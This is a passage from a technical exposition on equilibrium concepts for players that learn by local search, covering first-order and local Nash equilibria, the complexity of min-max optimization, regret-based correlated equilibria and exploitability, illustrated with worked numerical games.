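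Halpern and Pass reply that switching costs are real, since people often keep to policies they know are not optimal. They add that specific costs, such as a charge for memory, do restrict behaviour. Oliehoek and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about why a search is limited. They use their equilibrium to describe where training ends, and their theorem links the quality of the equilibrium to the quality of the search.

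These replies are convincing if the costs or the search method are specified independently of the policies being judged. The claim that two grim triggers are an equilibrium for automata with nine states is precise, and it becomes false at ten. But a failed search doesn't show how much the player has missed. Suppose a player that always defects faces the 31-state combination lock from the earlier section. Both earn 1 per round, and the lock's policy is a best response to constant defection. If the player tries a million random combinations out of a billion, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding the right one. It will probably conclude that it cannot improve, although opening the lock would raise its long-run average from 1 to 4.

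## Local search and local Nash equilibrium

A player whose policy is a neural network usually looks for a better policy by making many small changes to the one it has. The policy depends on a list of numbers called parameters, which in a neural network are the weights of its connections. Let θᵢ be player i's parameters and Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) its payoff when the others use θ₋ᵢ. The gradient ∇ᵢUᵢ lists how fast the payoff rises as each of the player's own parameters increases. In each step of gradient search, the player moves its parameters in the direction of the gradient:

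θᵢ ← P[θᵢ + η∇ᵢUᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)].

Here η is the step size, and P returns the parameters to the nearest permitted values if the step takes them out of range. The search stops when a step leaves the parameters unchanged, either because the gradient is zero or because it points out of the permitted range. This search is one of the limited searches that a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium allows for.

Local search can stop at a policy even when a distant policy would give the player a much higher payoff. Suppose the gradient of the player's payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving a distance δ from the stopping point can then raise that payoff by at most Lδ²/2, so no move shorter than √(2ε/L) gains more than ε.

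### A search that stops at the wrong peak

Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 a number y, both between −2 and 2, with payoffs

U₁ = −(x² − 1)² + 0.2x and U₂ = −(y − x)².

Player 2 does best by setting y equal to x. Player 1's payoff does not depend on y and has two peaks, one near −1 and a higher one near 1.

Player 1's gradient is −4x(x² − 1) + 0.2. At x = −1.5 this is 7.7, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step takes player 1 to −0.73. This slightly overshoots the lower peak, and the next steps go back through −0.85 and −0.92. The search stops near −0.974, where the payoff is about −0.197, and player 2 ends up at the same number. But player 1's global best response is near 1.024, with a payoff of about 0.202.

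Every point between −0.974 and about 0.654 gives player 1 a lower payoff than it already has. Player 1 would have to move by at least 1.63 to find any improvement, so testing smaller changes would never reveal the gain. The general guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.021 in this case, where L is 44 and ε = 0.01.

### Three definitions

Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026), in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*, call a set of policies x* a first-order Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every permitted policy xᵢ,

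∇ᵢUᵢ(x*) · (xᵢ − xᵢ*) ≤ 0.

In other words, no player can raise its own payoff at a positive rate by moving its policy in any allowed direction. Gradient steps leave exactly the points with this property unchanged. At least one such point exists if the gradients are continuous and each player's set of policies is closed, bounded and convex. Under these conditions, a simultaneous gradient step is a continuous map from the set of joint policies to itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves at least one point unchanged.

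In a local Nash equilibrium, there is some distance δ > 0 such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy by less than δ. Every local Nash equilibrium is also a first-order equilibrium, but the converse is false. The game above has three first-order equilibria, with x and y both at −0.974, −0.050 or 1.024. At −0.050, player 1's payoff is at the bottom of the valley between its two peaks, where the slope is zero but any small change would help. The other two points are local Nash equilibria, and only the one at 1.024 is a Nash equilibrium.

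A game may have no local Nash equilibrium. Suppose a hider and a chaser each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the chaser pays the hider the square of the distance between them. The chaser gains by moving closer whenever the numbers differ, and the hider gains by moving away whenever they are equal. Yet any pair of equal numbers is a first-order equilibrium, even though it gives the hider the lowest possible payoff, because the square of a distance has zero slope at zero.

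Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that local Nash equilibrium is the wrong concept for many problems in machine learning, because the players move in order. In adversarial training, for example, one player picks a classifier and the other then picks noise to fool it. Let the first player choose x to make f(x, y) low, and the second choose y to make it high. A local minimax point (x*, y*) has two properties. First, y* is the second player's best choice among those close to it. Second, for every sufficiently small ε, no small change in x lowers

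g(x) = max of f(x, y) over all y within ε of y*.

At a local minimax point, the first player takes into account that the second can adjust its choice slightly. For f = −x² + 5xy − y², the point (0, 0) is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. If y stayed at 0, the first player could lower f by moving x in either direction. But the second player would reply with y = 2.5x, which raises f to 5.25x².

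Jin and colleagues show that every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but that some games have neither. In the chase, whether a local minimax point exists depends on who moves first. If the hider moves first, every pair of equal numbers is a local minimax point, because the chaser can undo any small escape. If the chaser moves first, there is no such point. The hider's best local reply is to stay at an end of the interval, and the chaser gains by approaching that end. Once they meet there, staying is the hider's worst choice. The chaser's best choice overall is 1/2, which limits the hider's payoff to 1/4. Gradient search does not stop there, because the chaser's gradient points towards whichever end the hider has chosen.

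Authors use these names inconsistently. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) defines "local Nash equilibrium" by the first-order condition, whereas Jin and colleagues and Kosohorská and colleagues require that no player can gain by making a small change to its own policy. A local Nash equilibrium therefore always exists under the first definition but not under the second. The table assumes smooth payoffs and closed, bounded, convex sets of policies. The last two rows apply to two-player zero-sum games.

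| Concept | Condition | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| First-order equilibrium | No player's payoff rises at a positive rate in any permitted direction | Yes |
| Local Nash equilibrium | No player gains by a sufficiently small change | No |
| Local minimax point | The second player's choice is locally best, and the first gains by no small change once the second can adjust locally | No |
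| Global minimax point | The same, with all changes and all replies allowed | Yes |

### Searches that never settle

When several players search at once, they may never reach a stopping point. Suppose one player chooses x to lower xy, and the other chooses y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Simultaneous gradient steps replace x with x − ηy and y with y + ηx, so the squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

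(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step takes the players further from the equilibrium. With a step size of η = 0.1, they circle it about once every 63 steps, and each lap increases their distance from it by 37%. Smaller steps slow this drift but do not reverse it.

Extragradient steps fix this. The players take a trial step, calculate their gradients at the trial point, and use those gradients to step from where they started. In this game, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 61% of its original value after 100 steps. Optimistic steps have nearly the same effect but need only one new gradient per step. Each player moves by twice its current gradient minus its previous one to account for how the gradient is changing.

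These methods work well when f is convex in the minimising player's variables and concave in the other's, as xy is. According to *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020), methods that use only gradients can then approach an equilibrium with an error that shrinks polynomially in the number of steps. But extragradient steps don't help a player cross a valley. In the two-peak game, with a step size of 0.01, they also lead player 1 from −1.5 to −0.974.

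Even if the players converge, they may not reach a local Nash equilibrium. In the game with f = −x² + 5xy − y², small simultaneous steps converge to (0, 0) if the second player's step size is larger than the first's, and move away from (0, 0) if it is smaller. At (0, 0), the first player could gain from any small change if the second did not respond, but the second responds quickly enough that any such change leaves the first worse off. Jin and colleagues prove that as the ratio of the second player's step size to the first's grows without limit, the stable points become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

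### When a local search is enough

A first-order equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if each player's payoff is concave in its own policy, whatever the others do. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so if the payoff has no upward slope in any permitted direction, no policy at any distance does better. Player 2's payoff in the two-peak game is concave in y, so player 2 always ends at a global best response. The payoff has to be concave in the parameters that the player adjusts, and it generally isn't when those parameters are a neural network's weights.

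Mixed policies over a finite set are a special case. If a player chooses policy k with probability pₖ, and policy k has an expected payoff of uₖ against the others, the player's expected payoff is the sum of all pₖuₖ. This is linear in the probabilities, and therefore concave, so a player stops only when all the probability is on policies with the highest uₖ. This guarantee assumes the player can adjust each probability separately, and it covers only policies in the set. Even for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the complete set of policies would be far too large to list.

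A player can avoid this long list if its opponents are fixed and their behaviour depends only on a current state that the player can see. Its policy can then be a table with one probability for each action in each state. Suppose there are finitely many states and the player discounts later rewards. The gradient for an action in a state is proportional to the discounted time the player spends in that state times the value of taking the action there and then following the current policy. If the player spends some time in every state, the search can stop only when the policy uses none but the highest-valued actions in each state. The player's payoffs then satisfy the earlier equation for the best attainable payoff v(s). This equation has only one solution, so the policy is a global best response.

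The player must visit every state for local search to work. Suppose a 31-state combination lock opens after the player cooperates 30 times in a row, and a player with δ = 0.99 always defects. The player earns 1, while opening the lock would earn about 2.96. But cooperating once only lowers the player's payoff, and the gradients for the later states are zero because the player never reaches them, so the search stops immediately. If each match instead began in a random state, the player would first learn to cooperate when one move away from opening the lock, then when two moves away, and so on back to the start.

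This guarantee also requires the opponents to stay fixed. If they are learning too, each player searches for a best response to policies that keep changing, and the players may cycle, as they do with xy.

### How hard it is to find a local equilibrium

A single player facing fixed opponents can find an approximate stopping point quickly, even if its payoff is not concave. If the payoff is smooth and bounded, gradient search needs at most on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, where ε is the tolerance. Finding a point where two opposed players have both stopped can be much harder. Researchers classify this difficulty using the complexity class PPAD.

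The defining problem of PPAD, End-of-a-Line, concerns a directed graph with one node for every string of n bits. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. Two small circuits compute the next and previous nodes. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. The given line must end somewhere, but following it may take almost 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for n = 100. PPAD contains every search problem that a polynomial-time program can translate into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a finite two-player game is PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any PPAD-complete problem.

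Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate first-order equilibrium of a zero-sum game is PPAD-complete when joint constraints let one player's choice limit the other's options. The problem remains hard even at moderate accuracy, with 1/ε polynomial in the number of parameters. They also proved that any algorithm that can only query payoffs and gradients at chosen points may need exponentially many queries.

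In one-player search, each improvement raises the player's payoff, so the payoff measures progress and the player can never return to an earlier point. In a zero-sum game, one player's improvement lowers the other's payoff. Either player's payoff may therefore take the same values repeatedly without measuring progress, and the path of improvements may form a loop.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that constraints alone can make an equilibrium hard to find. The problem is PPAD-hard when each player has its own constraint that depends on the other's choice, even if the payoff is linear in each player's variables.

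This left open whether the problem is still hard when players choose independently, as they do in most games. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that it is. Hardness proofs for equilibria often make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by being close, the other gains by moving away. The earlier proofs used joint constraints to keep the players close. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a game from two hard problems. If the players' variables correctly represent the values in a certain circuit, an equilibrium solves the first problem. If they misrepresent a value somewhere, the players must be close together there, which solves the second.

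Later work in 2026 extends this result in three directions:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, prove that an algorithm that relies on payoff and gradient queries may need exponentially many of them, even with independent choices. This holds whether or not PPAD problems are hard, and even if the algorithm can compute for as long as it likes between queries.
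- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, show that the problem is PPAD-hard for very simple payoffs. It is enough to have a sum of products of at most two different variables, with each variable in at most three terms.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, consider players who each choose a single number. They prove that finding an equilibrium to many digits is hard for CLS, the class of problems that belong both to PPAD and to a similar class for local search. A deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries, or about 10^10 for ε = 10^(−20).

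With only two parameters, a computer can still reach moderate accuracy by checking a fine grid. The difficulty with many parameters arises even at moderate accuracy, so it is more relevant to neural networks.

The result on quadratic payoffs also applies to games between two teams whose members share a payoff but choose separately. Each member's payoff is linear in its own variable, so a first-order equilibrium, though defined by a local condition, is a Nash equilibrium among the members. Finding one is still PPAD-hard. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves PPAD-completeness for two players against two.

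These are all worst-case results. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that these results explain why GANs and other adversarial systems are hard to train, but their proof does not show that the payoffs in such systems resemble the ones it constructs. If the payoff is concave in one player's variables and the players choose independently, the number of queries needed is polynomial in 1/ε and the number of parameters, even if the other player's problem is not convex.

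Some algorithms avoid cycling without requiring concavity. Kosohorská and colleagues extend one of these, STON'R, from two-player zero-sum games to games with any number of players and any smooth payoffs that meet mild conditions. It starts at a corner of the permitted range and adjusts one variable at a time until that variable meets the first-order condition, while changing the earlier variables so that they still meet theirs. If it reaches a boundary, it backtracks. It converges to a first-order equilibrium, but this may take a very long time. In the two-peak game, it starts at x = y = −2 and stops at −0.974, the same inferior equilibrium that gradient search reaches. Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, responds to the hardness results by replacing single points with probability distributions over joint policies.

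### Does a local equilibrium explain behaviour?

In the two-peak game, the first-order condition allows three outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how the players search. With small steps, player 1 stops at −0.974 if it starts to the left of −0.050 and at 1.024 if it starts to the right. A random starting point in the permitted range leads to the lower peak a little under half the time.

The step size can matter as much. Starting from −1.5, player 1 reaches −0.974 with a step size of 0.1. With a step size of 0.2, player 1 crosses the valley to 0.04 on the first step and then climbs to 1.024.

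The choice of parameters can have the same effect. Suppose player 1 adjusts a parameter θ with x = √2 × θ. Kosohorská and colleagues show that such rescaling doesn't change the set of first-order equilibria. But each gradient step now moves x twice as far, so a step size of 0.1 also leads to 1.024. Other choices of parameter do change the set. With x = θ³, the payoff has zero slope at θ = 0, so x = y = 0 becomes a first-order equilibrium, although player 1 could still gain by slightly increasing x. If player 1 instead adjusts the probability of playing 1.024 rather than −0.974, its payoff is linear in that probability, and the inferior equilibrium disappears.

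Soleymani and colleagues identify a more general obstacle. They construct a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Its first-order equilibria consist of a closed loop of six straight edges and one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic search rule can leave all these equilibria unchanged and bring every starting point close to them within some fixed number of steps.

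The loop is an obstacle because such a rule would lead to a contradiction. The space of joint policies has no holes, so we can shrink the loop to a point within it. If we applied the rule many times to every stage of this shrinking, the original loop would stay where it is, while all the later stages would move close to the equilibria. The loop would then shrink to a point without leaving its immediate surroundings, which is as impossible as shrinking a rubber band to a point while it is wrapped around a pole.

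The theorem applies to gradient, extragradient and optimistic steps, and the obstacle remains after small changes to the payoffs. But it rules out only a demanding condition. The two-peak game fails that condition for a simpler reason: its equilibria are three separate points, and a continuous rule that leaves all three in place cannot send a whole interval of starting points close to them. With small steps, gradient search still settles from every starting point in that game. The theorem also does not rule out rules that settle on one selected equilibrium, or random or discontinuous rules.

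Once there is evidence that players who search by small steps have reached a local equilibrium, the equilibrium can explain why they stay there. Explaining why they reached that equilibrium and not another also requires their starting points, parameters and step sizes. Nash equilibrium has a similar gap when a game has several equilibria. But unlike a Nash equilibrium, a local equilibrium can depend on how the players represent their policies, so "player 1 cannot improve" is incomplete without a description of the changes that player 1 can make.

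## Correlated equilibria with local deviations

It can be very hard to find a single set of policies at which every player's local search stops. It is often easier to find a probability distribution over sets of policies under which no player gains on average from small changes to its own policy. Such a distribution can link the players' choices, for example through a signal they all see.

### A shared coin

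Suppose two people want to go to a concert together, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, use these payoffs:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In one Nash equilibrium, each player independently goes to their preferred concert with probability 3/5. They often miss each other, and each earns an average of 1.2. If they instead toss a coin and both go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails, each earns an average of 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a player who goes to the other concert is alone there and earns 0.

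More generally, a mediator can draw a policy for each player from a distribution that everyone knows, and tell each player only its own policy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by using a rule to replace the policy it is told to use. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always using the same policy.

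The coarse version is weaker. Suppose player 1 can also stay at home, in which case both players earn 0. The mediator sends both players to Bach with probability 0.45 and both to Stravinsky with probability 0.45. With probability 0.1, it tells player 1 to stay at home and player 2 to go to Bach. Each player earns 2.25 on average by obeying. Player 1 would earn at most 1.65 on average by always doing the same thing, and player 2 at most 1.35, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because player 1 could gain another 0.3 on average by going to Bach whenever the mediator says to stay at home.

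### Deviation rules and regret

The two concepts differ only in the deviations they consider. Let Φᵢ be any set of rules φ that turn one policy of player i into another. A distribution over joint policies x is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium if, for every player i and every rule φ in Φᵢ,

E[Uᵢ(φ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[Uᵢ(x)] + ε.

Greenwald and Jafari introduced this definition in 2003. It gives coarse correlated equilibrium when the set consists of all constant rules, which always return the same policy, and correlated equilibrium when the set consists of all rules. The set can also be limited to rules that make only small changes.

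Players can reach such a distribution by playing the game repeatedly and adjusting their policies. Each round here is a complete play of the game. Let uₜ(x) be the payoff that a player would have received in round t from policy x, given what the others did. The player's Φ-regret after T rounds is the most it could have gained by applying one rule throughout:

max over φ in Φᵢ of Σ [uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − uₜ(xₜ)], summed over rounds 1 to T.

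Suppose we choose one of the T rounds at random and each player uses its policy from that round. A rule's expected gain is then its total gain divided by T. If no player's regret exceeds 200 after 10,000 rounds, the history of play is a 0.02-approximate Φ-equilibrium. The players need no mediator while they learn. Each only has to keep its own regret low, and their choices become correlated because they respond to each other.

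### Rules that move a player far

A Φ-equilibrium can exist even if no local Nash equilibrium does. This happens in the chase from the previous section, where the chaser pays the hider the squared distance between their numbers. Suppose the hider tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, and the chaser chooses 1/2. The hider earns 1/4 at 0 or 1 and less anywhere else, and the chaser's expected loss is lowest at 1/2, so these choices form a Nash equilibrium in randomised policies. Such an equilibrium exists whenever payoffs are continuous and each player's set of policies is closed, bounded and convex. Since the players randomise independently, a player's own policy gives no information about the others' policies, so no rule for replacing it can improve that player's expected payoff. The distribution is therefore a Φ-equilibrium for essentially every set of rules.

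Coarse correlated equilibria are hard to find in non-concave games. In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) point out that these equilibria may need to mix infinitely many policies. They also show that finding one is NP-hard even with a single player, because the player must have nothing to gain by switching to any fixed policy, which requires finding a global maximum of its payoff.

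For a finite set of rules, however, they give an efficient algorithm, even if the rules change a player's policy a lot. The player gives each rule a weight that grows with the payoff the rule would have added so far. It then builds a chain of about √T policies, starting from any policy and getting each later one by applying a rule, newly drawn according to these weights, to the previous policy. It plays one policy from the chain at random.

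The chain ensures that applying one more randomly drawn rule hardly changes the expected payoff. Each policy moves one place along the chain, so the average gain depends only on the two ends and is at most 1/√T. The weights ensure that no single rule does much better than the random mixture of rules. An earlier method by Stoltz and Lugosi instead required a distribution that the random rule leaves exactly unchanged, which may be intractable to compute.

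If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each of n players has at most N rules, the history is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − β after

64(log N + log(n/β))/ε²

rounds. Suppose the hider in the chase considers only "always play 0" and "always play 1". If the chaser plays y, these rules earn y² and (1 − y)², which add up to at least 1/2. One of them must therefore average at least 1/4 over the whole history. So in any 0.05-approximate equilibrium, the hider earns at least 0.2. If the chaser also has at most two rules, about 153,000 rounds are enough to reach one with 99% probability.

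These two rules work well because the hider's best policies are at the ends. In a game with 100 parameters, a grid with ten values per parameter has 10^100 points. Including a constant rule for each point would raise the number of rounds only to about six million, but the player would have to evaluate all 10^100 rules in every round. Cai and colleagues extend the method to some infinite sets of rules, but its running time is then exponential in the number of parameters.

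### Rules that make small changes

A rule is δ-local if it never moves a policy by more than δ. Even the smallest useful sets of such rules are infinite, because they include changes in every direction, but Cai and colleagues find efficient methods for three families of these rules. In the table, L limits how fast a player's gradient can change, and ε is the error that remains after finitely many rounds.

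| What the rules do | Method | Largest remaining gain | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector, then return to the nearest permitted policy | Gradient steps | ε + Lδ²/2 | Order 1/ε² |
| The same | Optimistic gradient steps by all players | ε + Lδ²/2 | Order 1/ε^(4/3) |
| Move a fixed fraction of the way to a fixed policy | Gradient steps | ε + Lδ²/2 | Order 1/ε² |
| Take a weighted average of finitely many local rules | A chain, as for finite sets | ε + Lδ² | Order 1/ε² |

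The result for optimistic steps needs a slightly stronger assumption, that a player's gradient also changes smoothly with the other players' policies.

Small differences between rules can matter. One rule moves a policy in a fixed direction and stops at the boundary of the permitted set, while another returns it to the nearest permitted policy, which may slide it along the boundary. Against rules that stop, the regret of gradient steps can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case the average gain from deviating never vanishes.

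The proofs replace each payoff with its linear approximation at the current policy. Gradient methods keep regret low for these linear payoffs, even if the real payoffs are not concave. The approximation error, at most Lδ²/2, does not shrink with more learning, so, as with a single local search, δ must be smaller than √(2ε/L) to guarantee a total gain of at most ε.

The chase shows how this works with numbers. The gradients are at most G = 2, the interval has length D = 1, and L = 2. For fixed shifts of at most δ = 0.1, the average regret from gradient steps is at most

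2G√(δ(δ + D)/T) + Lδ²/2.

The second term is 0.01. With a step size of 0.00125, the first term falls to 0.01 after 17,600 rounds, so no such shift can gain more than 0.02.

Suppose the hider starts at 0.6 and the chaser at 0.4. Both move right by 0.0005 per round until the hider reaches 1 after 800 rounds. The chaser then closes the gap, and they spend most of the remaining rounds almost together. Over all 17,600 rounds, the hider's best small shift would have been 0.1 to the left, gaining it about 0.007 per round. If the players continued forever, this gain would approach 0.01, which equals Lδ²/2. The players end up close to a first-order equilibrium, which is the worst outcome for the hider.

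The guarantee is informative only if it improves on the limit Gδ, the most that any move of length δ can gain. In the chase, this limit is 0.2. In the two-peak game from the previous section, L is 44 and G is 24.2, so Lδ²/2 exceeds Gδ once δ is above 1.1. Player 1 has to move by at least 1.63 to find a better policy, so the guarantee is uninformative for any move that would help.

Better algorithms cannot remove this restriction in general. Cai and colleagues prove that if the rules include all δ-local changes, reaching an error that shrinks faster than δ² is NP-hard, even with one player. It remains NP-hard if the rules include only moves towards fixed policies and one other rule.

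### Other ways to define a local deviation

According to Cai and colleagues, *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (Hazan, Singh and Zhang, 2017) instead averages a player's payoff functions over the last w rounds and measures local regret by how close the player is to a stopping point of this average. Averaging makes the target less erratic, but the resulting equilibrium does not describe stability under a distribution of joint policies. To reach it, each player also has to face the average of its last w payoff functions for several rounds, which requires coordination between players that Cai and colleagues' gradient methods do not need.

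Ahunbay lets the direction of a deviation depend on the current policies, and calls the equilibrium coarse if the directions are the gradients of some function h. A fixed shift by v corresponds to h(x) = v · x, and a move towards a fixed policy x′ corresponds to h(x) = −|x − x′|²/2, so these gradient directions include two of the families in the table.

Gradient steps keep the average gain from short deviations along ∇h small for every smooth function h. The gain from such a deviation depends on how closely ∇h lines up with the payoff gradient, and when players take a gradient step, h changes in proportion to that gain. Summed over all rounds, these changes roughly equal the difference between the final and initial values of h, which stays bounded. If all players use the same step sizes, shrinking as 1/√t, the average gain over T rounds falls roughly as 1/√T under suitable conditions on the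 sets of policies.

These conditions allow play that never settles. In the earlier game in which one player lowers xy and the other raises it, endless circling around (0, 0) satisfies them, because h returns to its initial value after every lap. A rule that moves x in proportion to −y and y in proportion to x would exclude circling, because the two players' combined gain from it is initially proportional to x² + y², which is zero only at the equilibrium. These directions are not the gradient of any function. For such rules, Ahunbay's method has to compute fixed points, which is tractable if the directions depend linearly on the policies. In matching pennies, a careful choice of such rules makes play itself converge to the equilibrium.

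Zhang and colleagues measure a deviation by its slope at the current policy instead of limiting its length. In their local Φ-equilibrium, every player i and rule φ must satisfy

E[∇ᵢUᵢ(x) · (φ(xᵢ) − xᵢ)] ≤ ε.

The new policy φ(xᵢ) may be far away, but the condition depends only on how fast the payoff starts to rise in its direction. The definition needs no limit L or step length δ.

If the rules are linear, a program can find such an equilibrium in time polynomial in d and log(B/ε), where d is the number of parameters and B bounds the size of the gradients. Every linear rule leaves some joint policy unchanged and so gains nothing there. The program searches for a linear rule that gains at every joint policy, and for each candidate it collects a policy at which the candidate gains nothing. It stops when some mixture of these policies is an equilibrium, meaning that no linear rule gains more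 than ε on average over the mixture.

Reducing ε from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) multiplies 1/ε² by 100 million but only triples log(1/ε). However, Zhang and colleagues note that their fast algorithm relies on the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice. They also offer a more practical regret-based method, which needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds. In their general framework, nonlinear rules can make the problem PPAD-hard. A single quadratic rule is enough, because a solution may have to include a policy that the rule leaves almost unchanged, and finding one can be hard.

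An equilibrium of this kind also limits the gain from short moves. A rule that moves a player at most a fraction δ/D of the way to φ(xᵢ) increases that player's payoff by at most δε/D + Lδ²/2. A smaller ε reduces only the first term. In the chase, both players staying at 1 is an exact equilibrium under this definition, although the hider would gain by moving any distance.

### Avoiding only the worst response

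Another way to weaken Nash equilibrium is to demand less of each player. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding*, require only that no player choose a worst response, meaning an action strictly worse than every alternative given what the others do. A player with 100 actions then has to avoid at most one.

In some games, players choose single actions without randomising, and logical circuits compute the payoffs. Deciding whether such a game has a combination of actions in which no player chooses a worst response is NP-complete for any fixed number of actions per player, as is deciding whether it has a pure Nash equilibrium. With two actions, the problems are the same, because avoiding the worse action means choosing a best one. It is surprising that the problem remains NP-complete with more actions, when a player can avoid a worst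 response without choosing a best one.

The proof translates a logical formula into a game. When players have three actions, 0, 1 and 2, each variable becomes a group of three players. Everyone earns a bonus of 4 if each group agrees on 0 or 1 and these values make the formula true. Player k of a group also earns the remainder when k plus the sum of the group's actions is divided by 3. The three remainders in a group are always 0, 1 and 2 in some order. Without the bonus, the player with remainder 0 is choosing its worst response, because either of its other actions would earn more. With the bonus, every player would earn less by switching. A combination of actions in which no player chooses its worst response therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

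In potential games, one function tracks every player's gains from switching strategies, so a pure Nash equilibrium always exists. Even there, finding a combination of strategies in which no player plays a worst response is as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium. Both problems are PLS-complete, so they are among the hardest problems of finding a local optimum.

How hard it is to find a combination of actions in which players avoid their worst responses depends on how many players must do so. Suppose 1,000 players have 100 actions each. A random action avoids the worst response with probability at least 0.99, so trying random combinations soon produces one in which 980 players avoid it. In general, guaranteeing this for more than 99% of the players is NP-hard. If players must instead choose a best response, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed share of players above 1%.

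Randomising has a very different effect in the game built from a formula. If all players choose their actions uniformly at random, then without the bonus each action would earn a player 1 on average, and no player could gain by switching. With 20 variables, the bonus is so unlikely that it changes the gain from any switch by less than 10^(−21). Uniform random play is therefore an extremely accurate approximate equilibrium whether or not the formula has a solution, so finding it does not require solving the formula.

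Yet whenever the bonus does not occur, someone in each group is playing a worst response. The players cannot use this because they do not know who it is before they act. Even if players only have to avoid worst responses, a single combination must satisfy all of them at once, whereas a distribution has to satisfy them only on average, so different combinations can make up for each other. Ahunbay and colleagues leave open how randomised policies affect their problem in general, and note that their results concern worst-case games.

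### Playing the equilibrium

The learning guarantees apply to the distribution of play over all rounds. To keep playing that distribution after training, the players would have to store their past policies and use a shared random number to choose a round. If they choose rounds separately, they may lose the benefit of correlation. Two concertgoers who toss separate coins earn 1.25 each on average, half of what they earn with a shared coin.

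A player also cannot safely replace the distribution with its average policy. In the randomised equilibrium of the chase, the hider's average position is 1/2, where the chaser waits. Playing that average would earn the hider 0 instead of 1/4. Cai and colleagues cite zero-sum games in which gradient methods never converge and even the average of their policies is not a stopping point.

A player may also be missing a very large gain. In the 17,600 rounds of the chase, the hider earned about 0.002 per round. It would have earned about 0.96 per round by always playing 0 against the same sequence of choices by the chaser. The chaser would have followed it, but regret is calculated with the other player's choices held fixed. No fixed shift of at most 0.1 would have gained the hider even 0.01 per round, so it could discover the larger gain only by testing policies much further away.

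## Testing an equilibrium claim with an approximate best response

In the chase, the hider's regret was small only because the comparison left out distant policies. Exploitability compares against all of them. For a set of policies π, one per player, it adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are:

NashConv(π) = Σ [max over π′ᵢ of Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)], summed over all players i.

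The sum is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, call this sum exploitability, whereas Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), use that name for the sum divided by the number of players. A two-player result of 0.5 under the first definition is therefore 0.25 under the second.

If a tester cannot compute the maxima, the tester can put in the responses bᵢ that a search has found:

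Σ [Uᵢ(bᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)] ≤ NashConv(π).

The gain a player gets by switching to the response found by any search is a lower bound on the gain from switching to a best response, because no response earns more than a best response. A large gain therefore refutes a claim of equilibrium, but a small one doesn't show that the gain from a best response is also small.

Suppose both players always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A search that tries only rock and scissors finds payoffs of 0 and −1, so it reports no possible gain. Paper would earn 1, the most the game allows. Playing more matches would make the payoff estimates for rock and scissors more precise, but the search would still not try paper.

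A failed search for an improvement is stronger evidence of equilibrium if the search was likely to find any improvement that existed. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the policies are an equilibrium. If the search finds an existing improvement 90% of the time, its failure raises that probability to 91%. If it finds one 10% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%.

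### Games small enough for an exact answer

In a small enough game, a program can compute the maxima by working backwards from every possible ending. The best-known large example is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) credits much of the progress in this game to the ability to measure exploitability. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues essentially solved the game with their program Cepheus, whose policy fills 11 terabytes and took over 900 CPU-years to compute.

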